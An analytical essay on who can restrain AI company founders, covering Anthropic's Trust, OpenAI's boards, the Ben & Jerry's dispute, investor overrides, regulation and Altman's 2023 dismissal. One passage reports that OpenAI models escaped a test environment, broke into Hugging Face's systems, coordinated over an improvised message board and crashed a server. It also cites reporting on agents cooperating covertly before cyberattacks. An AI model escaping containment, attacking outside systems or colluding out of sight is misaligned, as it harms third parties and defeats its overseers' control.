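Having enough votes to dismiss a founder doesn't help if the people who hold them won't use them. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and those trustees chose their successors after consulting the company. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, is therefore among the people consulted about new trustees, and the trustees elect the directors who could dismiss him. Being consulted doesn't give him a veto, and trustees would be foolish to appoint someone without asking whether the company knew of a problem. But a candidate known to want a new chief executive might not be appointed.

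Anthropic answers doubts about the trustees' independence by saying that they hold no equity and are independent of its managers and investors. This removes the most obvious reason to favour a profitable release, but a trustee could still hope for a job at the company. Cuéllar left the Trust seven months after joining it to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect affected Cuéllar's decisions, and the company may simply have hired a capable person it already knew. Still, other trustees have now seen that good relations with the company can lead to a senior post there. A rule that former trustees must wait several years before working for Anthropic would help and have few drawbacks.

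Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report on the prospectus. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but exempts companies in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Founder LLC's votes make Anthropic eligible for this exemption.

A founder's place on the committee changes little for the three seats that the founders already control, but it could matter more for the Trust's seats. Although the trustees make the final choice, they are outsiders with other jobs and might welcome a list of names. If they relied on the committee's list, a founder would have screened the people who judge the founders. The committee would have little effect if the trustees did their own search.

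OpenAI has a similar weakness, since Altman has a seat on the Foundation's board, which appoints the company's directors. Its agreements with the attorneys general call for a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain could find no public confirmation that the committee existed. Altman is the only manager on either board, but Vélez and Vince both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. A director whose bank uses OpenAI's products may find it awkward to argue for holding back a new product.

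Directors do not always obey the person to whom they owe their seats. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, after years of serving on a board with a co-founder. But nearly all of them left soon afterwards, and Fried and Reiter presume that OpenAI chose their replacements partly because it expected them to behave differently. They doubt that the new directors will soon put investors' money at risk for the mission. Rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would protect the public less than it once might have, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere.

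The directors of OpenAI's Foundation also have something close to a financial stake in the company. The Foundation owned 26% of it when the new structure took effect. That holding was worth about $130 billion then and close to $200 billion by September 2026. The directors can't keep this money, but they decide which causes receive it. If a long delay cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would have about $20 billion less to give away. A director might sincerely believe that spending $20 billion on medical research would do more good than the delay. Anthropic's Trust owns no such stake, so its trustees don't face this temptation.

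### What the guardians can find out

Directors can only act on what they know, and most of that information comes from the founder's staff. At OpenAI, Kolter can attend all the company board's meetings and see what the board learns about safety decisions. This access helps only if the company's managers have noticed a problem.

OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models had been using an improvised message board since May 12, 2026. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7 after a repair. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

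Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI says is overseeing the investigation, heard about the warning signs in June. If managers reported them, the committee let the tests continue; if not, the company withheld the information the committee most needed. Managers may also not have understood the signs well enough to think them worth reporting, a problem that a right to attend meetings would not fix.

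Staff working for the committee might have asked more questions. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not be his full view of the Foundation's role. But a committee with power over every release needs at least a few people who can read the test results and don't report to Altman.

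Anthropic's trustees have less direct access. The company must give the Trust advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Fried and Reiter put the notice period for certain major transactions at five days, which is enough time to call the directors but leaves very little time to replace one. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, but their real influence comes from choosing directors who will ask difficult questions for them.

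Much about the Trust was still secret shortly before the listing. In October 2026, loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might limit which directors the trustees can choose. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, focuses on the stockholders, who can change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent if a large majority of them agree. It argues that Anthropic has never shown publicly that the trustees could do anything the stockholders dislike.

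## The view that investors must be able to dismiss the mission's guardians

Fried and Reiter consider the stockholders' power over the Trust the most valuable safeguard in Anthropic's structure, whereas that critic considers it a flaw. They share the common worry that guardians will do too little, but they think guardians may also do too much, harming investors and leaving the mission worse off than if the guardians had done nothing.

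An ordinary director who makes a costly mistake can lose the next election, and often owns shares that fall in value. A guardian who has no shares and answers to no voters has neither reason to be careful. The company can't give guardians a reason by tying their pay to results, because nobody can measure how much a decision benefited humanity. Conscience may make guardians careful anyway, but Fried and Reiter don't think investors should rely on it.

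Investors who share this worry will pay less for the company's shares. If they see a 5% chance that the guardians will destroy the company, a share otherwise worth $100 is worth about $95 to them, and the company must sell a larger stake to raise the same money. One of the paper's two authors told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, the company might well ask the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement.

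Fried and Reiter call the danger "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company that is their first example. Their other example is OpenAI, whose directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and took him back within days. Most of the documents they cite are public, but Fried discloses having served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, without naming the dispute or the side.

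### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. Unilever could not dismiss the independent directors, who held most of the board's seats and chose their own successors. Only a majority of those directors could remove one of them.

Under the agreement, Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand, and could block any use of the Ben & Jerry's name that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity.

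For two decades the directors and Unilever kept their quarrels private. The directors approved flavours that supported progressive causes and at times considered suing Unilever. The directors say they also persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, after objecting that the closure would devastate the local economy. If so, the guardians did what the founders had hoped they would do.

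The arrangement broke down over Israel. Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's there under licence since the late 1980s, and the licence also covered territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In about 2014, activists began pressing the directors to end sales in that territory. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took a growing interest in the issue.

On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence at the end of 2022, because selling in the territories was "inconsistent with our values". The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, also promised that the company would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The directors publicly disowned that promise. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse sales based on location, so the company would have struggled to keep the promise while leaving the territories.

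More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel. At least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever's shares or bonds. New York's fund alone had $111 million of Unilever's shares. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving Zinger the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand and everything else needed to run the business. Zinger could then sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories permanently, without needing anyone to renew a licence.

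Fried and Reiter argue that the decision on Israel was never part of the directors' job. The founding documents listed eleven priorities, such as sustainability, charity and ingredients, and described the mission as "nonpartisan". The directors relied on their responsibility for the social mission, which the merger agreement allowed to evolve as long as it stayed consistent with its history. Both readings are arguable. This is a general weakness of guardianship, because a mission broad enough to last for decades leaves its guardians to decide what it means. Unilever had no quick way to get a ruling from anyone else.

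### After the licence dispute

The directors sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to its reasonable consent. In 2023 it also agreed to spend $2 million a year, for at least ten years, on Palestinian almonds or direct help for the farmers who grow them. The two sides then disputed Mittal's choice of charities, and an arbitrator found Unilever's refusal reasonable. The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging among other things that Unilever had blocked the company from speaking about Israel.

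Jerry Greenfield resigned from Ben & Jerry's in September 2025, saying it had lost the independence promised in the sale. The company still had its independent directors at the time, with all their formal powers. He complained that the guardians could no longer protect the mission from the owner, which is the opposite of Fried and Reiter's complaint.

In December 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, and kept 19.9% of it. Magnum gave the independent directors a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the owner had appointed.

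The former directors challenged the new rules in court. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that the foundation, a charity the company had funded, joined the suit in March 2026 after Magnum stopped its payments. Magnum replied that it remained committed to funding the charity and that its changes followed the merger agreement.

On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed major portions of the case against Unilever (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Magnum welcomed the ruling (Mishra, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*, 2026). The next month, Magnum accused Mittal of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Magnum is Mittal's opponent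 in the dispute, so the accusation needs independent support. If it is true, it adds to the case for letting someone outside a self-perpetuating board remove its members.

Ben Cohen, the other founder, has asked Magnum to sell the company to investors who share its values and has threatened a boycott of Magnum's other brands. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, that the dispute was about "the heart and soul of Ben & Jerry's". The founders gave up their votes in 2000, and Cohen's main remaining power is public pressure.

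### What the boycott cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter write in a short summary of their argument that the licence decision led to a battle in which Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions in market value. The resignation and the loss both happened, but the decision may have had little to do with either.

Unilever lost almost $10 billion in value in a very short period in July 2021. The boycott announcement came on a Monday. That Thursday, Business Insider reported that Unilever's shares had fallen by up to 6%, and in its headline attributed the company's weaker profit outlook to rising commodity prices. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so a 6% fall would be $9 billion, nearly the whole loss. Fried and Reiter cite this article and mention the disappointing results in their full paper, but they don't try to separate the effect of the results from that of the boycott.

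In September 2022, fourteen months after the licence decision, the chief executive, Alan Jope, announced that he planned to retire. The Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite puts his departure after the arrival of an activist investor and the "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy the drugmaker GSK's consumer health business. The investor, Nelson Peltz, had urged Jope to end the boycott, so the boycott probably played some part in Jope's departure, but Unilever had given shareholders other reasons to be unhappy.

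The payments traceable to the dispute are much smaller. The $5 million for charities and ten years of almond money add up to $25 million, and Unilever gets almonds for some of it. New York's holding was less than a tenth of 1% of Unilever's value, and when a pension fund sells shares, another investor buys them. Legal fees, management time and lost customers would add to the total. The directors' decision certainly harmed Unilever, but the evidence doesn't show that it cost billions.

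Fried and Reiter are on firmer ground when they say that the directors defeated their own aim. The directors wanted the ice cream out of the territories, and Zinger can now sell it there forever. But this happened because Unilever controlled the business and could go around them. Directors with full control could simply have let the licence expire, while directors with no power over licences could not have started the fight. Either arrangement would have avoided this particular failure, and an investor and a supporter of the mission would choose differently between them. (Fried and Reiter also allow that the directors may have cared more about taking a stand than about whether it worked.)

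Magnum's removal of the directors raises a similar difficulty. If the courts ultimately uphold it, the owner could have dismissed the guardians all along, and Ben & Jerry's was never a clear example of guardians whom nobody could dismiss. Fried and Reiter answer that the directors dispute whether the removal was legal, and that everyone, including Unilever, behaved for more than four years as if the directors could not be removed.

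### The investor override at Anthropic

In November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at the company. Israel told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The investor override, which Fried and Reiter call a kill switch, is one feature that supports his answer.

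Lawyers who advised on the Trust explained it that October on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees and the stockholders can agree to change the Trust's terms, as could the trustees and the directors until the Trust gained the right to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the terms without the trustees, as a "failsafe" against them. The majority needed grows over time because the lawyers expected firm commitments to matter more as the technology became more powerful.

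Anthropic had not disclosed the size of that majority when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026. Longterm Wiki lists the requirement before November 2025 as 75% of the voting power, or majorities of the founders and preferred stockholders. The 75% figure is tentative because an AI model checked the entry and only partly confirmed it.

Anthropic appears to have kept some way to overrule the Trust after its listing. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports from the final prospectus that the Trust's Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. According to KSL, the company has also planned for that share's disappearance, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of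 IPO* (2026) had already described the employees' special shares as a tie-breaker on some issues. None of these accounts gives a percentage.

Whether outside investors could still use the override against the founders depends on which votes count. If the override follows the rules for general votes, Founder LLC's share carries 50.1% of the vote, so outsiders could succeed only if the founders agreed with them or were so divided that the LLC had to copy the other stockholders' votes. Protos quotes Anthropic's warning that buyers of ordinary shares cannot swing a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

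The override might instead count only ordinary Class A shares, of which the seven founders own about 22.4%. The table shows what each method would mean at three possible thresholds, assuming the founders vote together and the threshold applies to all existing votes, not just those cast.

| Majority needed | Class F counts: portion of the other votes the founders need to use the override | Only Class A counts: portion of the other votes outsiders need to use it against the founders |
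|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 14% | 86% |
| 75% | 35% | 97% |
| 85% | 61% | Impossible |

If only Class A shares count, outsiders would need to vote almost unanimously to reach 75%, and they could fail if a few large funds didn't vote. Counting the Class N shares that Google and Amazon hold would make 75% easier to reach, because the founders would hold a smaller portion of the total.

If the Class F share counts toward the override, then at a two-thirds threshold the founders would need only about one in seven of the other votes to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's structure includes this failsafe to protect stockholders from trustees who go too far, but the founders could now use it to escape trustees who were doing their job. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders also need the employees, the employees would be the main obstacle.

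In early 2026 each founder owned slightly less than 2% of the company, and Fried and Reiter expected a public share sale to dilute the founders and make it harder for them to obstruct the override. Anthropic created the Class F share before the sale, so the founders' voting power rose instead. The investors who bought the shares accepted this, which suggests that a working override mattered less to them than the paper's argument implies.

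The Class F share may not be permanent. According to Libnanews, its wind-down starts once there have been too few founders for 90 consecutive days, and takes another 450 days. Depending on the override's terms at the time, ordinary stockholders could then regain a usable override when the founders were no longer there to defend the mission.

### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Guardians and investors sometimes have compatible interests. Hershey's trustees, who depend on its profits to fund a school, would breach their duty if they chose directors who neglected profit. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors must put stockholders first. Some friction remains because directors may defer to the personal preferences of whoever runs the trust.

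The Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk has a similar arrangement. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors and has four aims. One is to give the company a stable basis for its business and research, which the foundation does largely by keeping control to deter takeovers. The other three are to support medical research, diabetes research in Danish hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. All three depend on the company's dividends, so the foundation and the other shareholders both gain when the company sells more medicine.

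Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla avoid the conflict differently, by having bodies that protect a purpose but no outside investors for those bodies to harm. An AI company that needs tens of billions of dollars for computers can hardly copy them.

An AI company could copy Hershey by giving its shares to a trust that funds hospitals. Investors would have little to fear from the trustees, but the trustees would have no duty to stop a profitable model from harming people outside the company. Hershey's structure is safe for investors because its mission requires them to give up very little, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions are valuable to the public mainly when investors must give up more.

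### What three cases can establish

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combine investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit, and two of them had public crises. The crisis at Ben & Jerry's came after 21 years, and the one at OpenAI came about four years after investors arrived. With so few cases, a different outcome at one company would greatly change the overall pattern.

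Anthropic's record is too short to show whether an override prevents such crises. Its Trust has existed only since 2023, and Ben & Jerry's also looked peaceful after three years. Fried and Reiter say they don't know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis. Besides the override, they list its youth, the people involved and the trustees' limited powers as possible reasons.

The paper also doesn't compare guardians with ordinary boards. Directors who answer to investors make expensive mistakes too, as Unilever's did with the GSK bid. Three companies are too few to show that guardians are unusually dangerous. That would require comparing how often each kind of board destroys value and how much harm to outsiders each prevents or allows.

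### Guardians who know they can be dismissed

A guardian whom investors can dismiss may give in to them when it matters most. Fried and Reiter reply that a large majority of investors is unlikely to remove guardians when humanity is truly in danger. Even investors who wanted to might fear public anger or government intervention. On this view, the override threatens only guardians whose conduct almost everyone considers unreasonable.

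People will rarely agree beforehand on whether the danger is real, and even when they do, shareholders can gain from a release that is bad for the public. Suppose the guardians of a company worth $2 trillion want to delay a model, which would cost shareholders $200 billion. Releasing it now carries a 2% risk of an accident that would do $20 trillion of damage to other people, an expected loss of $400 billion, so the public is better off with the delay. But shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss from the accident is only $40 billion (2% of $2 trillion), and they do better if the company releases the model now.

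Diversified investors have more reason to support the guardians than a fund with most of its money in the company, because a large enough accident would damage their other holdings too. A high threshold for overriding the guardians lets cautious investors block an override, which is a good argument for the rising majority in Anthropic's original design.

The override can change decisions even if investors never use it. Trustees who expect to lose a vote may approve the release, or choose directors who would never propose a delay, and no outsider would learn that the threat had worked. The threat may deter reckless trustees, but it also deters brave ones. Investors could instead have a narrower power to remove individual trustees, but not to choose their successors or end the Trust. This would keep some protection against misconduct, though trustees worried about keeping their seats might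 still yield.

Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether the public is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot remove. They accept that an investor override weakens guardians' ability to protect people, but they expect few companies to adopt guardians without one. A company whose guardians make it give up a dangerous but profitable project may also leave that project to a rival with no guardians, so they warn regulators not to rely on companies to adopt guardians voluntarily.

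## The view that only outside enforcement can be relied on

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley give the same warning from their experience on OpenAI's nonprofit board. Both voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and left when he returned. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) quotes their May 2024 article in The Economist, which concluded that a company cannot be left to govern itself as OpenAI did, "even with every advantage".

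OpenAI's directors had full legal control of the company, and investors could not vote them out. Toner and McCauley argued that if a board with these advantages could not hold a company to its mission, governments have to write rules for the company.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, published a rebuttal. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which reportedly rejected the idea that any safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. If so, the dismissal is weak evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because the directors weren't trying to stop one. But Toner complained that the board could not trust the chief executive, its main source of information about the company, and directors in that position may not learn of a safety concern at all.

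Toner gave a more general reason in evidence to a Senate subcommittee (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024). She said that AI companies need billions of dollars, compete fiercely for staff and have no agreed standard for when a model is safe enough, so some do only as much safety work as their launch dates allow. Serving on OpenAI's board, she said, had shown "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

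This pressure affects founders, independent directors and trustees, so moving power from one to another does not remove it. Suppose two companies each have a model that needs three more months of testing. A company that waits alone loses $10 billion of business to its rival, but if both wait, each loses only $1 billion. Each board would accept a loss of up to $5 billion to finish the tests. Neither can trust the other to wait, so both release their models early. A law requiring both companies to finish the tests would let both boards wait at an acceptable loss.

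According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), Toner told The Verge's podcast Decoder in November 2026 that we are in a bad way if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. The interviewer had asked about Altman, but the point applies equally to a founder whom everyone admires, who can still die, leave or make a mistake. Toner concluded that more people with more perspectives should take part. A good board, or Anthropic's seven founders, would go some way towards that, so her argument doesn't establish that the remedy must come from outside.

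A possible counterexample came in September 2026, when OpenAI delayed its latest model and paused the model's training and testing over safety concerns, though no law required it to. Toner called this a good decision in an NPR interview, published by WBOI as *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). However, OpenAI announced the pause after a series of public reports about misbehaving AI agents, and the day before AI chief executives were due to meet President Trump, so outside pressure may have contributed to the decision.

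### Who can enforce a mission from outside

A charity has no owners who can sue if its directors neglect its purpose, so American states make their attorneys general responsible for enforcing it. Because OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, it needed both states' attorneys general to accept its restructuring plan. That gave them a rare chance to bargain over how an AI company is governed.

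Under OpenAI's first plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the business. In April 2025, former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, nonprofits and law firms urged the attorneys general to prevent this in an open letter, according to The Elysian. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* argued that nonprofit control would not be enough, because directors appointed by a nonprofit may still choose profit over purpose. It said the new company's charter should put the mission ahead of any duty to make a profit, as OpenAI's existing rules did.

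The critics got much of this in October 2025. The attorneys general accepted terms that kept the nonprofit in control but put the mission first only on safety and security. When OpenAI's directors decide how much to charge for a useful medical model, for example, they can weigh the mission against shareholders' returns. Under the old rules, the mission had priority in those decisions too.

The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the agreement, which makes the terms more binding than a promise. But they can agree to loosen the terms, they have many other duties, and they depend on OpenAI's own safety committee to recognise a dangerous model. An attorney general's office can easily check whether OpenAI has set up the independent nominating committee it agreed to, but would struggle to judge whether a month of safety tests was enough.

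Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general has had a comparable opportunity there. Stockholders can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the mission, and the company's listing made it much easier to qualify to sue. Before the listing, they needed 2% of the shares, which would be $40 billion worth at a valuation of $2 trillion. Now they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price, which an advocacy group with a rich supporter could buy.

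It would probably still lose, because the statutory test is so lenient towards informed directors who have no conflict of interest. Shareholders who think the directors have given up too much profit have the same right.

Regulators could act without owning shares, but the American federal government has so far relied mainly on cooperation. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that developers voluntarily let intelligence agencies screen their most advanced models before release, and that Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating such models in August but decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the government applies it strictly. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection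 law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers, according to an Associated Press headline listed in Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Consumer law may cover a product that harms its users, but it is an indirect way to hold a company to its mission.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, tried to enforce the organisation's mission through a private lawsuit in 2024. He eventually sought to have Altman and Greg Brockman removed and the restructuring undone.

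Donors to a charity normally can't control how it uses their money. Musk therefore argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which would have bound OpenAI to use them for an agreed purpose. Fortune (2025) puts the gifts at around $45 million, and International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) puts them at $38 million. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* lists his other claims as unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had unfairly profited at his expense, and two kinds of fraud. According to Mondaq's *When Timing Controls The Outcome*, OpenAI replied that Musk had known about the move towards profit and had not objected.

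In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to immediately block OpenAI's restructuring. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that in January 2026 she found the evidence for a charitable trust unclear but let the claim go to trial. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reports that she also made the jury advisory, so its verdict would not bind her.

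The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. They found that any harm to Musk had come before the cut-off dates, which ran from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. Following the instructions on the verdict form, they skipped the remaining questions once they had found a claim late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Gonzalez Rogers adopted their verdict and rejected the claims without deciding that question either.

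Musk promised to appeal but can't ordinarily do so until the rest of the case ends. It still includes claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, for instance by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding rivals. The day after the verdict, Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which would allow an immediate appeal. By about October 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, the court had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. (Musk's company xAI does have an appeal under way against OpenAI, but in a separate case about trade secrets.)

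The two sides may also settle. On July 1 Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate. MLex (2026) quotes an order broad enough to cover every claim without a final judgment. A settlement could end the case without a court deciding whether OpenAI abandoned its founding purpose.

The case shows how hard it is to sue over a mission that changes gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, later took more money from Microsoft, and restructured in 2025. Someone who sued soon after the for-profit arm was created would have had little harm to point to, but the time limit for suing might have started then, even for someone who waited until the restructuring.

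Musk was also an awkward representative of the public because he owned a competitor and had proposed taking control of OpenAI in early 2018, either through a majority stake in a for-profit company or by merging it into Tesla. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a rival. Musk's motives don't make the claims false, but few people can afford such a case, and those who can will often have interests of their own. An attorney general would not have to prove a promise to any particular donor, so Musk's defeat is weak evidence of how a public case would go.

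### Amodei's proposal

In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a law that would give outsiders far more power over companies like Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training.

These powers would fill gaps in company governance. Outside testers would give directors information from people who don't report to the founder. Evaluators inside a lab could see experiments that the company never planned to release. OpenAI's safety committee may have no power to stop such experiments. A government that could block training could overrule Anthropic's seven founders, whom ordinary shareholders cannot outvote while the founders stay united.

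David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that a regulator ends up serving the companies it supervises, often by keeping out their competitors. Rules that cost each developer $50 million a year would hardly matter to Anthropic, but they could stop a startup from training a large model. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers centralised control of AI a greater danger than an AI takeover, because he thinks AI will shape nearly all the information people receive.

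A rule can help Anthropic commercially and also protect the public. The objection is a good reason to exempt small developers and to keep the companies from choosing or paying their own evaluators, but it gives no reason to think the tests would miss dangerous models.

Companies can also influence the people who write the rules. Shapira cites a New York Times report that OpenAI co-founder Brockman backed out of giving a second $25 million to a political campaign group for the AI industry. A founder whom no director will confront might therefore also influence who regulates the company. But the day after the November elections, Toner said that the industry's spending against candidates who wanted to regulate AI had not worked very well.

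An article in Lawfare warns that governments may become the most dangerous actors of all if they enter an AI arms race, and may have little desire to restrain the technology's destructive uses. A president who could block training might use that power to punish a company for refusing military work. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will not bend to political pressure, but a law granting that power would give politicians a new way to apply it. Published criteria for blocking training and a quick appeal to a court for companies would make abuse harder.

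### What outsiders need from insiders

OpenAI's directors had legal control of the company, yet they learned from Twitter that it had released ChatGPT. An inspector who visits now and then could easily know less. The law can give inspectors some advantages that directors lack, such as penalties for lying to them and protection from dismissal by the people they inspect, but inspectors still have to know what to ask for.

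Outside enforcers also need money and staff. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* mentions $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. Anthropic's purchases and leases for the coming year average about that much every 75 minutes. The hosts also say METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a "monopoly on trust". If only one or two groups have the skill and reputation to do this work, a government would struggle to replace any that became too friendly with the companies.

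Much of what outsiders need to know will come from employees. Toner said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that many people had bad things to say about Altman but were afraid of what would happen to them. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI, asked Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require testing before and after release, TechTarget reports. In her testimony, Toner asked for legal channels for safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover. That gap matters because an employee may see a company take a frightening risk that breaks no law. Legal protection would reduce the fear of dismissal, but many employees also own shares, and a report that delays a model could cost them and their friends a lot of money.

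Unsettled safety science is a problem for regulators as well as companies. Toner told the senators that no agreed method exists for assessing the risks of AI models. A regulator can still require a company to run certain tests, report accidents and let auditors in. It can't yet set a score below which a model is safe, so someone has to use judgement.

### What law could take over from a board

Law could take over the parts of a board's work that outsiders can check. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it described, and a regulator can forbid a release until the audit is finished. Courts can make companies pay for harm, although no company can pay for an accident that costs more than it is worth. When every competitor faces the same decision, such as how long to test, a common rule is better than relying on each board to choose caution on its own.

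Law is much less suited to choosing who runs the company. A chief executive can pass every required test while denying safety researchers the computing power they need, discouraging bad news and withholding information from directors. All of this may be legal, and few people would want a government to dismiss executives for poor judgement. The directors have to do that, sometimes because of a loss of trust that they could never prove in court.

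A law could make that job easier by requiring evaluators to send their findings to every director as well as to the government. A chief executive could then not keep a bad result from the board, and directors who ignored one could not later claim they had not been told.

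## Can a board dismiss a founder and make it last?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, because they had lost trust in him. They had the legal power to do so, but Altman was chief executive again in less than five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

Most of the detail about those days emerged later, some from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit and some from Farrow and Marantz's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), a New Yorker investigation.

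### How a majority formed

In the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) were founders who worked there. The three independent members were Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy.

The board was small partly because its members could not agree on whom to add. They had been fighting for more than a year, including over how to fill empty seats, according to press reports that Willison relays in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. The same reports say that researchers who later founded Anthropic had earlier asked the board to push Altman out, but failed and then left.

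Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In October 2025 he testified that this had not been feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). After several directors left in quick succession, a dismissal needed the votes of all four other directors if Altman and Brockman both opposed it.

The four-vote majority for dismissing Altman was fragile. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and he thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. If a friend of Altman's had taken her seat, a vote on dismissal would have tied at three to three.

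The independent directors also had doubts about Altman. In late 2022 he told the board that a safety panel had approved certain features of an upcoming model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026). McCauley heard from an employee that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without a required safety review. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes The New Yorker's report that Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it.

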